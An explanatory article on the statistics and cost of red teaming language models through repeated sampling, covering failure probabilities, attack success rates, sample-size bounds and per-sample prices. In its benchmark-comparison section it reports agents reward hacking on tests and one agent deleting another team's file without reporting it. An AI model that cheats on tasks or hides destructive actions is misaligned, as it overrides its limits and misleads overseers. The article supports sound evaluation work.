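# The cost of red teaming AI models when each probe needs many samples

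## Red teaming a model whose answers vary

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it for AI in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The *glossary of terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work and that they look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and ways to misuse the system. Red teaming a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, mostly consists of sending it messages and checking what comes back.

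A model can refuse a message the first time it is sent and give a harmful answer the second time. A tester who sends each message once therefore learns little about failures that happen one time in a thousand, but a public service with millions of users will run into them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a service receiving a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. To see such failures before release, a red team has to send the same message many times, and each repetition takes computing time and somebody's attention.

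### One attempt, from attacker to judge

An attempt begins with an attacker, either a person or a second language model (an attacker model). The attacker has a goal, such as getting the model under test (the *target model*) to help build a phishing website. The attacker turns this goal into a *probe* and sends it to the target model. A probe is one test input, or one scripted scenario if the system under test can take actions.

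The target runs with hidden instructions from its developer, a limit on the length of its answers and settings that control randomness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, include this configuration in their definition of the target system, which seems right, since changing it can change how often the model fails. The target then produces a *sample*, meaning one output or, for an agent, one complete run. A *judge*, human or machine, marks the sample as a failure or not. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as a stand-in for a true standard of harm that testers can rarely consult directly, so its verdicts contain errors, which become a bigger problem as the number of samples grows.

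### Where the variation comes from

Most of the randomness is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw. A setting called *temperature* divides the scores before the conversion, so at temperature T a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the decoder always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

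Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance, and that the compliant token has a probability of one in a thousand at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the probability drops to about one in a million. At temperature 0 the compliant token never appears, even though the model's scores for the two tokens are unchanged. An unlucky draw also affects the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one sampled token can lead an agent to a different search query or tool call, and from there to a different outcome.

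Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that greedy decoding, which is convenient for testers, is the dominant set-up in research on attacks against language models. They object that chatbots in practice sample their answers instead. A model can look robust under greedy decoding and still often produce harmful text under the ordinary settings that users get.

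In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels on different seeds. On Llama 3.1 8B, labels varied far more for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind of prompt, and hardly varied for the few prompts about self-harm.

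Larsen also found that at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still changed label. The judge's own inconsistency explains some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model. Much of the rest probably comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on.

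In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied across the twelve with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Computing in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision removed nearly all of this variation.

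Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads happen to run. Horace He disputes this kind of explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He argues that the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time, but that the batch changes because a server groups each request with whatever other customers are sending at that moment. He drew 1,000 greedy completions of a single harmless prompt from a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then split 992 to 8 at the 103rd. After he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. This result supports his explanation, which also fits the data of Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size. The fix slows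 the server down (42 seconds against 26 on one workload), and an outside tester who reaches the model over the internet cannot apply it.

Agents add a source of variation that changes to the model's arithmetic cannot remove. They read web pages, query databases and wait for other programs, all of which can change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed does not keep a web page from changing or a request from timing out. To start two runs from equal conditions, a tester has to record the tools' responses and replay them, or build a frozen copy of the environment.

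Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, running each configuration ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass, and scores still varied at temperature 0. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five. The benchmark tests skill and involved no attacks, but an agent that solves a task on only some runs can presumably misbehave on only some runs too.

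### Failure probability and attack success rate

Since a single answer is a draw from a distribution, the useful quantity is the *failure probability*, p, the chance that one sample from a given probe shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. It is specific to one probe and one configuration of the target, and in practice to one judge.

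Published results are usually an *attack success rate* (ASR) over a whole set of probes. ASR@1 is the share of probes that produce a failure when the tester draws one sample from each. ASR@N is the share that produce at least one failure in N samples. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the figure counts the goals an attacker reached, regardless of how many attempts that took.

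If the samples are independent and p stays fixed, a probe gets through N samples without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure (p = 0.001), the chance of seeing at least one failure is 9.5% with 100 samples and 63.2% with 1,000. While this chance is small, it is roughly p times the number of samples, N, and it rises more slowly as it nears 100%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for the chance of at least one failure in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, but caution that it may not apply to an attacker who adapts each attempt to the last reply, because p then changes between attempts.

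A tester who has drawn m samples from each probe can estimate ASR@N for any N up to m without drawing more. If c of a probe's samples are failures, the estimate for that probe is 1 − C(m − c, N)/C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of ten samples is a failure, a random five of the ten have a 50% chance of including it. Averaging the estimates over all the probes gives ASR@N. Bjarnason and colleagues use this estimator for an agent's successes, but it also works for failures.

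ASR@1 does not determine ASR@N. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 probes and both have an ASR@1 of 1%. If one model always fails on a single probe and never on the others, its ASR@100 is still 1%. If the other has a failure probability of 0.01 on every probe, its ASR@100 is about 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per prompt under 49 decoding settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures had lowered the failure probability of many prompts but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, which made those others more likely to fail at least once in 49 samples.

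The same paper shows how success rates can mislead when N is unstated. An earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another, but the first attack had 392 samples per prompt and the second had one. With 392 samples, a probe with a 0.01 probability of failure on each sample has a 98% chance of failing at least once, so the two success rates are very weak evidence of which attack is better.

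### Ten thousand samples per question

Angell and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what repeated sampling uncovers. They asked five models the 313 harmful questions in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using any jailbreak (a rewording or other trick meant to get past a model's refusals). The models' developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Each model gave one greedy answer per question and then 10,000 more at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million samples. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

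| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B that is a rise from five questions to roughly 230, and for Olmo-3-7B from one to 56. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after about 1,000 samples per question. A buyer comparing the two on the usual single answer per question would not have seen this reversal.

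The comparison changes two things at once, since the single answer was greedy and the 10,000 were not. Repetition probably did most of the work all the same, given how little the one-sample rate moved with decoding settings in the experiments of Chouldechova and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result on a smaller scale. Llama 2-7B produced no successes on 50 unmodified harmful requests in their main benchmark; with 100 samples per request, a language-model judge found a harmful answer to half of them. (A cruder judge, which only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, put it at 100%.)

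All five models in the table are small open models that don't reason at length before answering, and each question was a single message outside any conversation. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for the frontier systems of late 2026. The general pattern has also appeared in larger commercial models. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied the company's 2024 models and found many queries with small but non-zero failure probabilities. In most of their experiments, however, they calculated the probability of particular harmful text instead of sampling whole answers.

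### Three aims, three budgets

The number of samples needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from red teaming used for measurement. For budgeting, it helps to divide measurement further into estimating a rate and showing that the rate is below some limit.

A team that only wants to find a failure can stop at the first one. It can choose the most promising probes, even if they don't resemble anything a real user would type. If the model fails on a probe with probability 0.001, the first failure takes 1,000 samples on average; at 0.1, it takes ten. Improving the probes is therefore often more effective than sampling poor ones many times. The result is an example that a developer can study and fix, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

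Estimating how often failures occur requires sampling beyond the first failure, because one failure in 1,000 samples is compatible with a true probability several times higher or lower than 0.001. It also requires choosing which rate to measure. Jones and colleagues distinguish the highest failure probability among a set of queries, the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once. These measures can differ widely. If 1,000 queries each have a failure probability of 0.001, the highest failure probability is only 0.001, but running each query once produces at least one failure 63% of the time. The highest failure probability matters most when the concern is an attacker who wants a prompt that works reliably, while the chance of at least one failure matters when a single harmful answer would be a disaster.

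Showing that failures are rarer than a threshold takes more samples the lower the threshold is, and even a model that never fails must be tested with the full number. A short run of clean results is weak evidence. A probe with a failure probability of 0.001 produces no failures in 100 samples about 90% of the time, and none in 1,000 samples 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per question, and Olmo-3-7B produced no harmful answer on 82% of the questions. The true failure probability of any one of those questions could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about three in ten thousand, which would mean about 300 harmful answers in a million repetitions.

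## How many samples one probe needs

The limit of three in ten thousand for each of Olmo-3-7B's clean questions comes from a short calculation. The chance that n independent samples all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996, and the approximation is good once n reaches about 100. To plan a campaign, a tester can calculate the number of clean samples needed to exclude a failure probability p with 95% confidence, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Excluding a failure probability of 1% takes 299 clean samples, and excluding 0.01% takes 29,956. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the 299 only to 459, while lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many samples. A service large enough to need a threshold of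 one in a million would require about three million clean samples on a single probe.

### What a clean run proves

The 95% confidence level means that if a probe's true failure probability is above the bound, a run as clean as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. A tester who applies the rule to many probes will therefore set the bound too low for at most about 5% of them.

The probability that a particular clean probe is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad probes there were to begin with. Suppose that out of 1,000 probes, 900 fail 1% of the time and 100 never fail. After 299 samples each, about 45 of the 900 will have stayed clean by luck, as will all 100 that never fail, so 31% of the clean probes are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 had been bad, the share would be about half a percent. Red teams choose probes that they expect to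 work, which brings them closer to the first case.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. After a probe returns 10,000 clean samples, the true rate could be one in 20,000, one in a billion or zero, and the samples give little evidence about which.

The bound also doesn't carry over to a slightly different probe. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a question, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. Small changes to a prompt can also affect how agents behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. A bound calculated from the runs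 with that sentence would be badly wrong for the runs without it.

The tester has to fix n in advance, because stopping early requires a different kind of test. Restarting after a failure also breaks the guarantee. A probe with a 1% failure probability has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 299 samples. If the tester dismisses the first failure as a glitch and starts again, the chance that one of the two attempts has no failures is nearly 10%.

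A test that allows no failures is also hard for good models to pass. A model whose true failure probability is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, gets through 299 samples without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time. To avoid this, a tester can draw 473 samples and accept at most one failure, or draw 628 and accept at most two. Either rule still excludes 1% at 95% confidence, and the model with a failure probability of 0.1% then passes 92% or 97% of the time. The extra samples are probably worth buying for a developer who expects failures to be that rare, since the 299-sample test has about a one-in-four chance of being inconclusive.

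### Estimating a rate costs more than bounding it

A bound shows that failures are rarer than some limit. Estimating how rare they are takes many more samples. The usual estimate is the number of failures divided by n. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare failures the error matters in proportion to p, since being off by 0.1 percentage points is trivial when the rate is 20% and hopeless when it is 0.01%. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

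√((1 − p)/(np)).

When the failure rate p is small, the relative standard error of its estimate from n samples is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, which means about 100/p samples. At p = 0.01%, that is a million samples, whereas 30,000 samples with no failures would be enough to rule out the same rate with 95% confidence. Even with a million samples, the 95% interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

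Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 may take about a million samples. That would produce ten failures on average and a relative standard error of 32%, which is only enough to get the order of magnitude right. Reducing the error to 10% would take ten million samples.

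Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per question. With that many samples, a question the model fails 0.1% of the time gives about ten failures, but one it fails 0.01% of the time gives one on average and often none. Even 10,000 samples are therefore too few to rank questions the model fails so rarely.

With so few failures, the method for calculating the confidence interval matters. The textbook shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, which describes small counts poorly. If there are no failures, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true failure rate is exactly zero.

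The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of the possible counts. For 10 failures in 10,000 samples, its lower end is the value of p at which 10 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which 10 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This gives an interval of 0.048% to 0.184% around an estimate of 0.1%. The shortcut gives 0.038% to 0.162%, which is too low at both ends. The error at the upper end is more serious for a safety claim because it understates how often the model might fail. For a single failure in 1,000 samples, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

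Statisticians call these intervals exact because they contain the true value at least 95% of the time for any n and p. They are somewhat wider than necessary because counts are whole numbers and the method rounds cautiously. When there are no failures, the upper end of the two-sided interval is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the method assigns half of the 5% error to the lower end. A tester who only wants an upper limit can assign the full 5% to the upper end, which brings the bound back to about 3/n.

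### Many probes at once

Red teams usually test more than one probe. If a team tests 1,000 probes with 299 samples each, and every probe has a failure probability of 1% per sample, about 50 probes will show no failures by chance. The team would be wrong to conclude that the failure probability of those probes is below 1%.

To make a claim that holds for all K probes together, the tester can divide the permitted error among them, allowing each bound a 0.05/K chance of being wrong. The chance that any of the K bounds is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.05. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works even if results on different probes are related. Each probe then has to satisfy (1 − p)^n = 0.05/K, which takes about

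n ≈ ln(K/0.05)/p

clean samples. For K = 1,000 the logarithm is 9.9 instead of 3.0, so each probe needs 3.3 times as many samples as it would alone. For a million probes the factor is only 5.6. The correction is cheap because the chance of a clean run falls exponentially with n, so a modest number of extra samples makes an accidental clean run far less likely. The larger cost is simply that there are 1,000 probes to sample.

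| Failure probability | Clean samples to exclude it on one probe | Clean samples per probe to exclude it on 1,000 probes together | Samples to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 986 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,899 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99,030 | 999,900 |

Ruling out a 0.01% rate on all 1,000 probes would take 99 million samples in total. For Olmo-3-7B, correcting across all 313 questions raises the bound for each clean question from 0.03% to nearly 0.09%.

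Bounding the average failure probability across probes takes far fewer samples than bounding each probe's separately. If a tester draws three samples from each of 1,000 probes and all 3,000 are clean, the average failure probability is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, even if the probes differ from one another. But the upper bound for any single probe, based on its three clean samples, is 63%. How to split samples among probes therefore depends on whether the tester cares about the worst probe or the average.

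### Telling two models apart

Buyers often want to know which of two models fails less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

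A fivefold difference looks decisive, but both rates are low, so the number of cheating runs behind them may be small. The standard formula for the number of independent runs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equal models to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0473 / 0.00109, or about 340 runs per model. On average, the better model would cheat in about three of its runs and the worse model in about 14. The formula uses a bell curve approximation, and a standard correction for such small counts raises the requirement to about 400 runs per model.

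The number of samples needed grows quickly as the two rates get closer, because the formula divides by the square of their difference. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported how often five models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, according to a Chinese news article by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. If the runs are independent, the difference of 2.7 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2. Two models with the same underlying cheating rate would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 2,300 runs per model. GPT-5.4 did have the highest cheating rate of the five in this test, as the article's headline states, but that is weak evidence that it is the model most likely to cheat.

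### Runs that share a scenario

The figure of 340 assumes that each run is an independent draw from all the situations the tester cares about. According to Faisal, Gray Swan instead runs each variant of a scenario five times, and the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model, but no whole number of runs out of 125 rounds to 4.1%, so some scenarios presumably have several variants.

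Gray Swan calculates a cheating rate for each of 25 scenarios and averages the rates. A model that cheated in one run in five of a single scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If it cheated in every run of that scenario, it would average 4.0%. The whole gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore come from one scenario, and a different choice of scenarios could remove it.

The actual results may be less lopsided than this, but Fable 5.2 did show a similar pattern on a different benchmark. There, peralice found that it cheated very little in almost every environment. Two environments accounted for most of the cheating, and the average cheating rate across the whole benchmark was about 10%.

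When failures cluster like this, repeating a scenario mostly gives the same answer again. If an agent always exploits a particular loophole, the first run reveals it and the next four add almost nothing about how the agent would behave in other situations. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If every scenario has the same failure probability, ρ is 0 and each run counts as an independent run. If the model always cheats in some scenarios and never cheats in the others, ρ is 1 and all m runs of a scenario count as one. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

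Suppose a benchmark has ten scenarios, and an agent cheats in half of its runs in two of them and never in the others. The average cheating rate is 10%, and ρ, the correlation between runs in the same scenario, is 0.44. With a round value of 0.5 for ρ, 14 runs in each of 25 scenarios have a design effect of 7.5, so the 350 runs are equivalent to only 47 independent runs, far fewer than the 340 needed for the comparison. More runs per scenario would hardly help, because 25 scenarios with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 25/0.5 = 50 independent runs. To reach 340 with 25 scenarios, ρ would have to be below about 0.07.

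Human attackers' attempts also cluster. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, practically everyone who made a few hundred would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Part of the reason is probably that many entrants gave up early. Differences in skill and choice of target probably explain much of the rest, and either would make one person's attempts have similar outcomes.

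Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With 140 such runs per model, a test would detect a real difference between rates of 0.8% and 4.1% less than half the time. If Gray Swan calculated the interval by treating its runs as independent, the uncertainty about behaviour in new scenarios is even greater. Astra's ranking above the two Claude models is therefore plausible but not established. The gap between any of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

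A tester who cares only about these 25 scenarios can treat them as fixed. Enough repeated runs will then settle which model cheats more on them, usually with fewer runs than the formula for independent draws requires. Since both models face the same scenarios, the tester can also compare them scenario by scenario, which removes some of the noise if they tend to cheat in the same places. But this comparison also needs differences in several scenarios. A simple sign test counts only the scenarios where one model cheated more than the other. To reach the usual 5% significance level, Fable 5.2 would have to cheat more than Astra in at least six scenarios and less in none.

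To make a claim about agents' behaviour in general, the tester needs more scenarios. With five runs in each scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the tester needs about 1,020 runs per model, spread over 204 scenarios, to match the precision of 340 independent runs.

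## Compute, labour and time in a testing campaign

At 2026 prices, 1,020 runs of a web-browsing agent cost roughly $1,900, including an automated judge. Writing the 204 scenarios for those runs would probably cost far more. If an engineer can build and check one scenario a day, the job takes most of a working year. A campaign that sends one simple question 100,000 times needs almost no writing but has a large computing bill. To plan either campaign, a tester has to separate the costs that grow with the number of samples from those that don't.

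### The cost equation

For K probes with n samples each, the total cost is approximately

C = F + K·w + K·n·(t + j + e) + K·n·f·h.

| Term | What it pays for | Grows with the number of samples? |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed set-up: software to send probes and store results, test environments, checks on the judge | No |
| w | Writing and checking one probe | No |
| t | The target model's tokens for one sample | Yes |
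| j | The judge's tokens for one sample | Yes |
| e | Running the environment for one sample, such as servers and paid search services | Yes |
| f·h | Human review: the share f of samples that the judge flags, times the cost h of reviewing one | Yes |

Suppose set-up costs $20,000, each of 1,000 probes costs $20 to write, and each sample costs 2.5 cents, including the judge. The judge flags 0.5% of samples, and checking each flagged sample takes $5 worth of a person's time. With 299 samples per probe, set-up and writing cost $40,000, while sampling and review cost about $7,500 each. With 2,995 samples per probe, sampling and review rise to about $75,000 each, and the total rises from about $55,000 to about $190,000. Review costs as much as sampling even though a person checks only one sample in 200. Some review would still be needed if the target never failed, because the judge raises false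 alarms.

The set-up cost also recurs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes its pre-release tests, the company tightened the isolated environments for one of its automated attack tests. Two tasks then stopped working, so it removed them and added seven others. It also reran three earlier models to keep the results comparable, so changing the set-up added sampling costs too.

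### The price of one sample

Published costs for large attack campaigns are scarce, but experiments with similar workloads give usable unit prices. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Most games ran for ten rounds, so a trial is roughly as long as a scripted multi-turn conversation. The 51,906 trials cost $1,950, or just under four cents each. A trial cost about half a cent on the cheapest models, from Mistral and Alibaba, and 15.3 cents on Claude Opus 4.6. Claude models accounted for 18% of the trials and 53% of the cost.

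Affonso did not have to pay for a judge because a short program could read the chosen option from each answer. To save money, he ran nine frontier models only once in each combination of game and opponent, while he ran the cheaper models five times. A red team with a fixed budget faces the same pressure to sample expensive models least, and these are usually the models that matter most for safety.

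Agents cost more to test. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) ran 16 models once each on 100 web research tasks. The agent had to search, open and read pages, and return an answer with its sources, which took an average of about 47 model calls per run. The paper puts the cost of the 1,600 runs at $1,812 for the agents ($1.13 per run) and $1,131 for the automated judges ($0.71 per run). The agent cost ranged from $0.10 per run for GPT-6-Luna-Pro to $3.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

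The judging cost comes from recorded token counts, but the agents' cost is a high estimate because it assumes the provider charges full price each time it reprocesses the same text. Neither figure includes search services, hosting or staff.

The table applies these prices to the number of clean samples needed to exclude a failure probability of 1% or 0.1% on one probe. The agent rows include the average judging cost.

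| One sample | Cost per sample | 299 samples (excludes 1%) | 2,995 samples (excludes 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, Mistral or Alibaba model | $0.005 | $1.50 | $15 |
| Game, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.153 | $46 | $458 |
| Web research, GPT-6-Luna-Pro | $0.80 | $241 | $2,410 |
| Web research, average of 16 models | $1.84 | $550 | $5,510 |
| Web research, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $4.05 | $1,210 | $12,140 |

All of these costs are affordable for one probe. For 1,000 probes at the average agent price, ruling out a 1% rate on each probe separately costs $550,000, and ruling out a 0.1% rate costs $5.5 million.

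With the cheapest agent, judging a run costs about seven times as much as the run itself, though a red team could probably spend less. Liu and colleagues spent about $0.42 per run on checking the answers and the remaining $0.28 on locating where in the run the errors arose. A tester who only needs to know whether a sample is a failure can skip the second step. Liu and colleagues' judge also wrote new marking criteria for every run. If a tester repeats one probe thousands of times, the judge can write the criteria once, which moves that cost from j to w.

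### Why reasoning and long runs cost more

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In June 2026, the trade publication ITPro reported that Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. At those prices, a 500-token probe followed by a 300-token refusal costs two cents.

A reasoning model works through the problem in writing before it answers, and the customer normally pays for that text as output. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before the same refusal, each sample costs 27 cents instead of two, and 2,995 samples cost about $810 instead of $60. A tester can't always avoid this by turning the reasoning off. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only with reasoning on, and a version without it would be a different target, possibly with different failure probabilities.

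Long agent runs are expensive mainly because of input. A language model has no memory between calls, so the software that runs the agent normally sends the whole history each time. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the agent's k calls process about

a·k(k − 1)/2

input tokens in total. With 1,600 tokens per step, 47 calls process 1.7 million tokens, which is about the average in the LongSearchEval runs. Doubling the number of calls to 94 raises the total to 7.0 million, so a run twice as long costs about four times as much. Input made up 90% of the estimated cost of the agents in that experiment, even though the agents had written much of the text they were rereading.

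Many providers reduce the problem by storing the processed history and charging less when the customer sends it again. If 95% of the input were repeated text at a tenth of the usual price, the average LongSearchEval run would cost about $0.26 instead of $1.13. The discount also makes repeated samples cheaper than new probes, since all samples from one probe start with identical text. The saving is largest for probes with a long scripted history and a short answer. The discount doesn't apply to output, so it saves little on a short question that leads to a long chain of reasoning.

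Developers who test their own models don't pay list prices. Their cost is the hardware and electricity, plus the value of whatever else the chips could have been doing, and they rarely publish that figure. List prices are therefore a better guide to an outside evaluator's costs than to a developer's.

### Human hours

The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards so that the model would reproduce working attacks on publicly known software flaws. It sent more than 6,500 requests, an average of about one every 41 seconds, so the testers presumably automated part of the work. A second contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing it considered usable as a weapon.

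Labour was probably the larger cost for Trajectory Labs. At an assumed $150 an hour, 74 hours of work would have cost $11,100. The 6,500 requests would have cost about $1,100 at the price of Fable 5, assuming each used 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Cheaper tokens therefore save little when the attackers are human, and the cost depends mainly on how many useful attempts a person can make in an hour.

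The results also took expert time to interpret. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was a legitimate repair of a flaw, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into pieces that its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and disputing it would require expensive experts who understand the attack, the policy and what the weaker model could have done alone.

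Testing of the earlier Fable 5 took more hours. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different harmful requests. A later company statement, summarised by the security vendor Penligent, put the total at thousands of hours, counting work by the US government, AISI, private firms and internal teams.

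The zero-failure bound would work for hours as it does for samples if testers found jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour. The actual rate varies, since testers learn as they go and, as Gray Swan's contest suggested, differ greatly in skill. If it were constant, 1,000 hours without a jailbreak would exclude, at 95% confidence, any rate above three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours on average. The 74 hours on Fable 5.1 would exclude only a rate above about one every 25 hours for its narrower goal. Even an average of 333 hours per jailbreak is not much protection for a popular service, since 1,000 people trying for 20 minutes each would spend that much time in total.

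### How many attempts developers report

Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones ten times each on Mythos 5.1, which refused 90.3% of the malicious runs. This result takes up one line of a table in a document of more than 200 pages. Even if the model refuses a request all ten times, its failure rate on that request could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% for each of the 61 malicious requests would take about 183,000 runs, all of them refusals. If a coding run costs as much as the average web research run, those runs would cost $336,000.

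Other tests in the same document use similar numbers. In one, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the target per run, and Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model. Its test of online influence campaigns also uses eight runs per scenario at each difficulty level and reports the median score. The median is a reasonable measure of what a model can typically do, but it wouldn't change if one of the eight runs were far more harmful than the rest.

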